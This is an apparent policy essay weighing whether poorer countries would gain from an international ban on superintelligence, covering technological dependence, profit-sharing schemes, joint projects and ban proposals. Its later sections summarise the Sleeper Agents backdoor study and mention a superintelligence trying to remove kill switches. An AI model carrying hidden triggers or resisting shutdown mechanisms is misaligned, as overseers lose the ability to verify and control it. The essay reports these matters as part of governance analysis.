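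Leicht assumes that AI will keep improving, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that the best AI will eventually dominate the economy and government. Developers may serve foreign customers last because they are short of computing power, or because they worry that these customers will misuse a model or copy it through distillation. By late May 2026, a few American firms had been using Anthropic's Mythos for two months, while almost nobody abroad had access. The firms reportedly used it mainly to improve their security, but Leicht expects such delays to matter more as models get better at research and at running businesses.

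Leicht expects countries on the periphery to keep growing at roughly the pace of the past two centuries, with better health and more leisure. They would find something to export, perhaps tourism or handmade goods, and would eventually get some of the new inventions. But their exports would buy a shrinking share of the world's output, and they would have too little industrial or military strength to resist the countries at the centre. Leicht compares them to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships and missed the industrial revolution. Such a society might feel vindicated by reports of misery in Manchester and recognise its mistake only when steamships arrived.

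A government that sees this coming may be tempted to close off its economy, which Leicht thinks would make things worse. It might first require ministries to buy domestic AI, then restrict foreign AI for private companies too. Those companies would have to use worse tools than their foreign competitors, so they would lose customers and ask for protection of their own. The government would have to protect more and more of the economy, and the longer it did so, the more businesses would fail when the protection ended.

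South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but Leicht points out that they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country growing at 3 per cent while everyone else grew at 30 would become less ready to open up each year. The strategy would also reduce its leverage, because an AI superpower would have no use for a second-best copy of its own AI but might still want good machine tools or medicines.

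Leicht proposes that these countries pay for access to American AI, retrain workers who lose their jobs, and specialise in things that AI makes scarcer. This might keep them from falling so far behind, but they would have to accept what Leicht calls deeply entrenched technological dependence. A country that cared mostly about its independence could reasonably refuse to trade control for growth.

The essay is mainly about middle powers such as Japan, Germany and France. Leicht says that low- and middle-income countries have fewer options and, in many ways, a harder task, though they are also less likely to waste strategic assets because they usually have none. The prediction of steady growth may not apply to them. Germany could support a modern economy behind trade barriers, but Bangladesh could lose the clothing exports that pay for its imports even if it put up no barriers.

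### How past leads ended

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It was a close copy of an American design, which the Soviets had obtained partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and several of them, including Pakistan and North Korea, were poor when they built their first bomb.

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by law. It forbade skilled craftsmen to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in Derbyshire, left for America in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. The United States overtook Britain in manufacturing about a century later. Japan began to industrialise in the late nineteenth century and South Korea in the 1960s, and many countries still have little industry.

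Technology has reached poor countries faster over time, but this has not been enough for them to catch up. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), studied the spread of inventions over two centuries. They found that the delay before poor countries first adopted a new technology had shrunk, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely they used it had grown. Even if superintelligence became available everywhere within a few years, a country with an unreliable electricity supply might get little out of it.

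Leads like these ended through some mixture of copying, migration, rivalry and revolt. Superintelligence could weaken all four, though not equally.

Poorer states could still copy any product the leader sold, and an older AI could help their engineers take it apart. Copying an AI that never left its owner's servers would be much harder.

Migration spread knowledge because people carried it in their heads. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would stop once AI replaced human researchers. There would be no researchers to take designs home as Khan did, and a company could stop its AIs from leaking more easily than it could stop thousands of employees. But a thief who copied the AI itself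 would get all of it at once, whereas Slater had to rebuild his machines part by part. The thief would still need enough chips to run it.

Rivalry would disappear if one country won outright, and could weaken if the United States and China agreed to share control. But new rivals might appear inside the winning coalition. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them exclude the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then exclude the other 25. Fear of being excluded next might keep a coalition from excluding anyone. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single government could prevent its own population from splitting.

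Revolts have often succeeded against much better weapons because the occupier decided that control was not worth the casualties and expense. France had some 400,000 soldiers in Algeria during the war of independence and still left in 1962. If machines did the patrolling, the occupier would avoid most of the casualties, and surveillance might uncover a rebellion before it began. A country that depended on foreign AI but was not occupied would have no foreign army to fight. Its people could overthrow their own government and still need the same AI supplier.

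Dominant states have also lost their lead because rulers died and their successors had different goals. MacAskill says a state could prevent this by training an AI to enforce a constitution and giving it command of robot soldiers and police. The state would store copies of the AI in several places and occasionally run the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill thinks the upheaval of past centuries is weak evidence against such stability. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. He is not confident that anything like this will happen.

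### What "permanent" assumes

Dependence that lasted for ever would require several things beyond those needed for a long lead.

1. Followers must be unable to copy the leader's AI, or must gain too little from copying to catch up. Otherwise the leader must hold something that copying cannot give them, such as the energy of the solar system.
2. No rival, and no breakaway part of the leading coalition, may offer poorer states a better deal.
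3. The leader must go on wanting to keep others dependent, through every change of government.
4. The AI must stay obedient, or keep enforcing the same arrangement, the whole time.
5. Poorer states must never again have anything the leader needs or fears.

The assumption that the leading state will always want to exclude others looks especially doubtful if that state is a democracy. The United States dropped its 2025 caps on chip exports after four months and its ban on foreign access to Anthropic's best models after 18 days. A permanent policy of exclusion would have to survive every future election, unless a small group seized power or handed enforcement to an AI that voters could not overrule.

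Poorer states could have good reason to fear dependence even if it were temporary. If it lasted 40 years, it would span most people's working lives. In that time, a leading state could also claim resources in space, buy up mines and ports, and build the means to enforce its rules, which might make its lead permanent.

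## Guarantees of access or a share of the gains

A ban would deny poorer countries any benefits of superintelligence, so they have reason to want one only if nothing milder would protect them. The countries that control superintelligence might instead guarantee to supply the technology, share the profits, or leave other states alone. Governments of poorer states have so far asked for access to AI and a say in its rules.

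### What governments have asked for

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and now includes South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia. When its leaders met in New Delhi in September 2026, they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development, according to People's Daily Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). They also wanted countries to cooperate to make AI accessible, safe and reliable, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for equal participation in writing the rules.

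South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, came closest to asking for limits. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he wanted BRICS to set up an independent scientific body to evaluate AI, with safeguards that get stronger as models become more capable. Strong enough safeguards could stop a developer from building a model at all. But Ramaphosa also wanted investment in developing countries' own AI.

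In July 2025 BRICS leaders issued a separate statement that dealt briefly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks. They warned that if a few actors controlled AGI, it could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. The argument for a ban is similar, but the leaders instead wanted developers to do AGI research ethically and use the results to speed up growth. They also declared that every country has a right to benefit from, develop and use AI. A ban on superintelligence would restrict every country's right to develop AI.

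The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which African governments endorsed in 2024, mostly concerns using AI for development, building local skills and infrastructure, and limiting harms such as bias. The declaration of India's AI Impact Summit (2026) has similar aims. Its endorsers, including both producer states, took note of a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the endorsers made no concrete commitments.

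The heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. The next month, representatives of BRICS parliaments backed equitable access to AI and faster progress towards the UN's development goals, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). In China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), the Chinese economist Jiang Qingquan argues that countries should settle how everyone can get and use AI before they discuss regulating it.

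None of these governments or groups asked for a ban on superintelligence, but that is only weak evidence that poorer states would oppose one. BRICS decides by consensus, so China could have blocked any such request. The Indian summit was unlikely to call for a ban because its organizers wanted American and Chinese signatures. The African Union did not have to satisfy any AI-producing state, but it wrote its strategy when superintelligence seemed more remote. Wanting more of today's AI is also consistent with wanting a ban on superintelligence, since the ban would leave existing AI in use.

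### Why a later promise may not hold

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and save the cost of the war. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises when one side expects to become stronger. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows that bargaining can break down when power shifts far and fast. Superintelligence could cause such a shift:

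1. While a producer state is building superintelligence, it needs other countries' chips, minerals or consent, and promises them a share of the gains in return.
2. They help, it succeeds, and it no longer needs them.
3. The share falls due. Paying it now costs the producer state something, while refusing costs it almost nothing.
4. Countries that foresee this will refuse to help, or will ask for payment in advance.

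Suppose two states divide 100 a year for ten years. By starting a conflict this year, the weaker one could secure 40 a year, or 400 in all, after subtracting its losses from the conflict. If it waits, it can insist on only 5 a year from next year. Even if the stronger state gave it all of this year's 100, the weaker one could count on only 145 over the ten years. A promise of 40 a year would satisfy both sides today, but the stronger state would have no reason to keep it. An asset that yielded 40 a year would solve the problem if the stronger state could hand it over now and never take it back.

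In Powell's account, the weaker state can still fight, but most poorer states could only withhold minerals, refuse consent or campaign for a ban. Malawi has a more basic problem. Producer states need so little from it that they have no reason to promise it anything.

A promise is easier to keep if it costs little, and voters in a country that had become a hundred times richer might happily give away 1 per cent of its output. The record of foreign aid is mixed, however. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income. In 2024 only four countries in the main group of donors met it, and the group as a whole gave about a third of 1 per cent. That still came to more than $200 billion, but the donors decide how much to give and can cut it when they like.

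### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformation of the economy could produce them. The rate would rise with profits, as in an income tax, but the bands would be set as percentages of world output.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe about a tenth of its profits:

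| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in this band ($ billion) | Rate | Payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 268 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2,412 | 1% | 24.12 |
| 1% to 10% | 2,320 | 20% | 464 |
| Above 10% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | | 488.12 |

Ten billion people would get about $49 each. If the company's profits equalled half of world output, it would owe about $58 trillion, or $5,800 per person, which is more than ten times average income in Malawi today. Payments under the clause would be largest in the extreme case that poorer countries have most reason to fear.

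The windfall clause would raise far less if several companies shared the profits. Five companies earning $1 trillion each would owe only $36.6 billion between them, because none would earn enough to reach the 20 per cent rate. Competition between them might help poorer countries by lowering prices. But a single company could reduce what it owes by splitting itself into five on paper, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry about clever accounting.

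A company might sign because the commitment looks cheap at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion. After discounting for the long wait, they put the expected cost today at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. With a 20 per cent chance, the same method would give $13 billion. Companies therefore become harder to persuade to sign as superintelligence gets closer.

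The clause would be easier to enforce than a promise between states, because even a very rich company would probably remain weaker than its own government, whose courts could make it pay. But that government might prefer to spend the money at home. O'Keefe and colleagues see the ability to send money abroad as one of the clause's main advantages over taxation. They also suggest that the clause could release a company from its duties if its taxes and donations together became too high. A producer state could then keep the money for its own voters by raising the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the donations, so Malawi might have no claim it could take to court.

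OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it, for the benefit of humanity. In 2025 the company abolished the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of its shares, with a right to more if the share price rose enough. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for the change, but people in other countries, whom the original promise was also meant to benefit, had no say. The nonprofit may gain from the change, since it now owns shares instead of waiting for profits that might never have reached the cap.

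### Sharing money, services or technology

*Democratising AI* (2023) gives two reasons for sharing AI's profits internationally: to stop the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, and to compensate people for the work AI learned from. The second reason would make the payments closer to wages than to charity. Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish between sharing money, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the resources for building them, such as chips and data.

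Guaranteed access is the option closest to what BRICS governments have requested, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested such a guarantee. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. In March 2021, as infections in India surged, the Indian government restricted exports to keep doses for its own people. COVAX delivered about 900 million doses that year, while rich countries had already bought more than they needed.

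COVAX's contracts with the manufacturer could not bind the government of the country where the factory was. Guaranteed access to AI would have the same weakness if the computers running it were in Texas. The American government would be more tempted to override the guarantee if chips were scarce.

A country is safer with things it already holds, such as downloaded models and chips on its own territory, but these go out of date. Shares in AI companies would not, because their value would grow with the companies. Congo's royalty of about $480 million on its basic annual cobalt quota would buy roughly 0.05 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion. If the company became a hundred times as valuable, the stake would be worth $48 billion, or more than $400 for each person in Congo today. But the company could fail or lose to a rival, and Congo needs the money now for schools and roads. A fund that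 bought shares in many companies on behalf of many poorer states would reduce the risk of relying on one company.

Shares also depend on a promise, because a producer state could confiscate them. In 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion belonging to Afghanistan's central bank, and in 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves. Still, a government that weakened shareholders' rights in general would hurt its own pensioners, so it would have to single out foreign owners. It would be harder to single out a fund with a hundred member states than one government that the United States disliked.

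### A jointly owned project

Countries could also build superintelligence together and own it jointly. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Its members would share the benefits, and no other organisation in the world would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, so a state could support it as a compromise between a complete ban and a race.

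William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model. Comsat, an American company, at first held a share of about 61 per cent. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent and let small states join with a share as small as 0.05 per cent. Intelsat charged every country the same rate for the same use of its satellites. More than 140 countries had joined by the time its members privatised it in 2001.

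The United States had the best rockets and satellites, but it needed partners because an international call required a ground station at each end. An American satellite would have been much less useful if no one in Nigeria could receive its signal. The United States therefore needed its partners for as long as the satellites operated. A superintelligence in Texas could design a battery or run an American factory without equipment in Nigeria.

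Legal ownership would be worth little if one member had all the machines on its territory, because that member could seize them. Members could reduce this risk by each holding part of the key needed to unlock the AI. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. In the simplest case, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves can require three or more holders.

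If seven states each held part of the key to the AI and unlocking it required five parts, any three states could block it. If only two of the seven were poorer states, the other five could run the AI without them. Poorer states would need at least three of the seven parts, or reliable allies, to have a veto. The host could also copy the AI once it was running, because the unlocked version would be in the machines' memory. The members would need inspectors in the data centre or a way to disable it from outside, and they would have to be sure that the host wasn't building another one in secret.

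### Davidson's plan for middle powers

Tom Davidson's plan for middle powers, which Forethought published in 2026, deals with the commitment problem. Davidson assumes that the United States is likely to build superintelligence first but may need help to beat China. Under his plan, liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would help the United States now in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology.

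In the first stage, these countries would try to stay useful. They could host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies, and build the factories and robots that AI needs to produce anything. They would also have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denied them access. Davidson admits that this threat is far outside what politicians would consider at present. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines if the United States broke its word once it no longer needed their help. This would keep the consequences of refusal severe in step 3 above, but only if the switches still worked against a superintelligence trying to remove them.

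The second stage is a fallback in case the United States becomes dominant anyway. Davidson suggests that middle powers first demand a pause, which the United States might refuse if it thought the risk of losing control of the AI was low. They would also demand a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone crush them. The original argument assumed an obedient superintelligence, but this one would disobey its owners if they ordered an attack on Japan, for example. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not use its AI to conquer them.

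In the optimistic version, the United States gives up little, because it doesn't want to conquer Japan and it gets Japan's cooperation in return. But Davidson also describes a pessimistic version, in which the promise would have to be impossible for the United States to break. It could not retrain the AI, replace it with a newer one, change the law, or send the army to destroy the data centres. That would mean permanently giving an AI political and military power over the United States, which Americans might well consider insane. Davidson thinks a gradual path is more realistic, with more and more control passing to AI that respects other states, and no clear moment when people lose the ability to take it back.

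### What poorer states could offer

Most poorer states could not follow the first stage of this plan. They don't make chips, few have spare electricity for large data centres, and they can't invest billions in AI companies. Congo could offer minerals, and many governments could offer diplomatic support or permission for inspections. Some could also threaten to turn to China, but that would worry Washington much less than the same threat from Taiwan or the Netherlands.

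Poorer states might still benefit from a bargain that middle powers made for themselves. Davidson argues that middle powers should press for military AI designed to obey international law, which protects Malawi's borders as well as Japan's. The United States would give up almost nothing by including Malawi, since it has no wish to conquer either country. A guarantee of equal access to AI would be harder to extend, because every extra country would use computing power. Middle powers that had supplied chips in exchange for access might not want to share it with countries that had contributed nothing.

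A rule against attacking other states would also fail to address much of the fear of losing control. The United States could obey the rule and still switch off the AI that ran another country's hospitals. Davidson also suggests training the superintelligence to guarantee middle powers equal access. To protect poorer states, the designers would have to give them the same guarantee and decide what the AI should do if its owners no longer wanted to pay for it.

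### Checking limits built into the AI

Other countries would need a way to check that the limits were real. They could begin by asking for the documents that tell the AI how to behave. Davidson wants middle powers to demand these documents now for the powerful AI that the American government uses. But a published rule doesn't show what the AI has learned to do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An AI might likewise pass every test of its respect for other states and still contain a secret exception.

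Besides inspecting the AI thoroughly, inspectors would have to know that the AI they tested was the one in use, and that no combination of people and other AIs could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war, which is much harder than checking a technical property of a machine.

Few poorer states have experts who could do such work, so a shared body like the one Ramaphosa proposed would help them. It would need access to the American and Chinese governments' most secret systems, including military ones. But the UN's panel and dialogue on AI exclude military AI, as do the BRICS guidelines of 2025. Davidson warns middle powers that their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead. The same is true of poorer states, so they would have to ask for this access soon if they wanted to trade anything for it.

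## Whether poorer countries have reason to prefer a ban

An enforced international ban on superintelligence would deny its benefits to rich and poor countries alike. Premise 5 is that poorer countries would still be better off with a ban. Whether they would be depends heavily on how much of the benefit they could expect without one, and on how dangerous superintelligence would be for everyone.

### What a ban would forbid

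The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in October 2025. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support. It does not specify whose support counts. Americans would be much more likely than Malawians to share in the gains, so they might agree to lift the ban sooner.

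The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods, has drafted a full treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Their draft therefore limits the number of computing operations in its training:

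| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The draft's upper limit on computing power for training is a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models, and between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale. The draft also bans research into better training methods. Such research has cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes a hundred times as much computing power today.

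Little would change at first for most people in poorer countries. A nurse in Malawi could still ask an existing model about a patient's symptoms. But a government that wanted its own AI would have less freedom. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would therefore take 8.4 × 10^23 operations, which Ghana could do only with American and Chinese approval. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which the draft forbids.

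Under the treaty, even running a large model could require inspections. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building that inspectors could visit. Running one copy of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, would exceed that limit, because it needs about twenty H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Treaty members would also refuse to supply AI chips to countries that didn't join.

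MIRI's treaty needs the United States and China from the start, but the treaty Amadori and colleagues propose for middle powers would begin without them. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside the treaty and imports of AI services from them. If a country went ahead with dangerous research, members would jointly move from sanctions to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. A poorer state that joined early could therefore lose some American AI services it already used and face American retaliation.

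This plan gives poorer states something to bargain with. The treaty would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its people. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9 per cent of its population. To reach 20 per cent, they would need new members with nearly 900 million people, roughly the combined population of Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh. But India alone has enough people to meet the requirement, so no other poorer state could ask for very much.

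### Proposals in late 2026

Bills to ban superintelligence are before the US and British legislatures. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, attributes them to fears that powerful AI will escape human control, a different worry from the loss of poorer states' bargaining power.

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the country. More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was the wrong approach, and bills of this kind rarely become law without its support.

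The American bill, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, shows how hard it is to write a ban that leaves existing AI in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. If so, the bill would take away tools that poorer countries already have, which would make it much worse for them than the ban in premise 5.

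National leaders have jointly asked for less than a ban. On 21 September, leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want compulsory testing before companies release models, common standards, and perhaps an international institution that would convene governments when AI passed certain levels of capability. The signatories, including those from Kenya, South Africa, Moldova, Kazakhstan and Türkiye, also want stronger oversight without a wider gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They don't mention a ban, though one would prevent superintelligence from widening that gap.

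The same week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *Statement*, FLI's response to these speeches, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants a full prohibition before another warning shot. Miotti co-wrote the 2023 MAGIC proposal for a jointly owned project.

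France's president, Emmanuel Macron, followed with the Paris Call in November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting their AI down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked means of enforcement. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) refers to building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". This is closer than a ban to what most poorer states have requested.

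### Bostrom's argument for going ahead

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Bostrom did much to popularise the idea that superintelligence could end humanity, and he still takes that danger seriously.

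In the simplest version of the argument, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that cured ageing would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

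Most of the paper is about when to build superintelligence, since waiting gives researchers time to make it safer. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which research reduces it. The wait that maximises life expectancy is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the formula gives a negative number, waiting doesn't help. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. People with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19 per cent. People with 30 years left should wait 7.2 years and accept a risk of 24 per cent.

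Bostrom concludes that poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than rich people do. He argues that they "have less to lose and more to gain", because their present lives are harder and abundance would improve them more. People in poor countries also tend to die younger, which leaves them less time to wait. Bostrom points out that the younger populations of these countries narrow the gap in remaining years of life but don't close it. A government that gave extra weight to the interests of the worst-off would have a further reason to hurry.

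This is a strong argument against a ban if everyone who survives the launch gets the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question, the main one for poorer countries, outside the scope of the paper.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and, if all goes well, only one person in six (about the proportion who live in high-income countries) gets the 1,400 years. Everyone else still has 40 years. The world's average life expectancy rises from 40 to about 213 years, but for five people in six it falls to 32, because they share the risk but gain no extra years.

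But exclusion would have to be nearly complete for this to happen. If a poor person had a 1 per cent chance of getting the treatment, life expectancy would be 0.8 × (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40), or about 43 years, which is slightly better than 40, though few people would take that bet. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year of life worth less than the last. With the value the paper takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 instead of 35 times, before any discounting of the future. A poor person would then need about a 2 per cent chance of getting the treatment to break even.

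In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today and measures mainly their wellbeing, although many of them also care about future generations. Haggstrom expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for friends and family, but only for those who already exist.

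Haggstrom would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Poorer states have roughly two-thirds of the world's people, so no majority would be possible without some of those people. This would give poorer states a veto even if nobody needed their labour or minerals. But the veto would be a moral claim, and they would still have to persuade the producer states to respect it.

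Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. If pressed for a practical lesson, he would favor moving quickly towards superintelligence and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers could test the actual system. That pause might also be poorer countries' last chance to negotiate for access, though they would probably have little leverage by then.

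### Comparing a ban with exclusion

A simple calculation shows how much exclusion it takes to make a ban attractive. Let welfare in poorer countries be 1 under a ban, 0 after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and 10 if superintelligence works and its owners share the gains fully. The numbers measure how good people's lives are, so 10 does not mean ten times the income. Let c be the chance of catastrophe, s the chance of full sharing if there is no catastrophe, and E the welfare of poorer countries if the owners exclude them. Without a ban, their expected welfare is

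(1 − c) × [10s + E(1 − s)].

Suppose c is 20 per cent and exclusion leaves poorer countries as well off as a ban would, so E is 1. Expected welfare is then 0.8 × (1 + 9s). A ban, which gives welfare of 1, is better only if s is below 0.25/9, or about 3 per cent. The result is the same if poorer countries are certain to get a fraction s of the gain instead of having a chance s of all of it.

If exclusion makes them worse off and halves their welfare to 0.5, the expected value is 0.8 × (0.5 + 9.5s). A ban is then better if s is below 0.75/9.5, or about 8 per cent. If G is welfare with full sharing, the general condition is

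s < [1/(1 − c) − E]/(G − E).

The table gives the chance of full sharing below which a ban is better:

| Risk of catastrophe | E = 1, G = 10 | E = 0.5, G = 10 | E = 1, G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ban never better | 5.3% | Ban never better |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 25% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | Ban always better |

These figures don't depend on how far a country falls behind others. If poorer countries stay at 1, the calculation is the same whether the United States rises to 10 or 1,000. People may mind being far poorer than others, but their resentment would count in favour of a ban only if it were strong enough to lower their own welfare.

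Becoming worse off matters more, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. When that risk is 5 per cent, a fall to 0.5 raises the threshold almost tenfold, from 0.6 to 5.8 per cent. Such a fall is more plausible for Bangladesh, with its clothing exports, than for Malawi, so Bangladesh has a stronger economic reason to want a ban, even though it is richer.

Losing control over their own affairs could matter to poorer countries even if they got a full share. Suppose people would give up half of their welfare to avoid permanent dependence on a foreign supplier. Full sharing is then worth 5 to them and exclusion 0.5. At a 20 per cent risk, a ban is better if the chance of full sharing is below about 17 per cent. At the same risk, they would prefer a ban to a guaranteed full share only if they would give up more than 87.5 per cent of their welfare for independence. Some people who lived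 under colonial rule might have made that choice, but it is a strong assumption to make about a farmer with a sick child.

The loss of bargaining power is a good reason for a ban only if it makes poorer countries worse off in absolute terms, excludes them from almost all of the gains, or takes away independence that they value for its own sake. They could lose all their leverage and still benefit substantially from superintelligence if its owners were moderately generous or could not stop factories in India from copying medicines it developed.

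The estimate of 3 per cent assumes that full sharing would raise welfare greatly and that a ban would be permanent, and both assumptions favour going ahead. If full sharing only doubled welfare, the threshold at a 20 per cent risk would be 25 per cent. MIRI and FLI both want to lift the ban once superintelligence is safe. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a ban eventually gives way to safe superintelligence with full sharing, and otherwise welfare stays at 1. The ban is then worth 3.7, which is better than going ahead at the same 20 per cent risk if the chance of full sharing without a ban is below about 40 per cent.

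This figure is too favourable to a ban because it ignores everyone who would die while waiting. But a ban might give poorer countries time to negotiate for a share while producer states still needed something from them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the ban. Poorer states could ask for a binding sharing agreement as another condition.

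### Who would run the ban

A ban could preserve the present order, in which the United States and China have the best AI and poorer states have little. American and Chinese companies would keep models that nobody else could legally match. AI would also get cheaper more slowly, because MIRI's draft would prohibit some of the research that lowers its cost. Jobs already lost to existing models, such as some office work outsourced to poorer countries, might not come back.

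Poorer countries can now catch up by putting their workers to better use, which full automation would prevent. This route is slow. A country with a fiftieth of American income per person would take almost two centuries to draw level, even if it grew two percentage points faster than the United States every year. A ban would keep the route open to all poorer countries, but it would be most valuable to those already growing fast, such as Vietnam.

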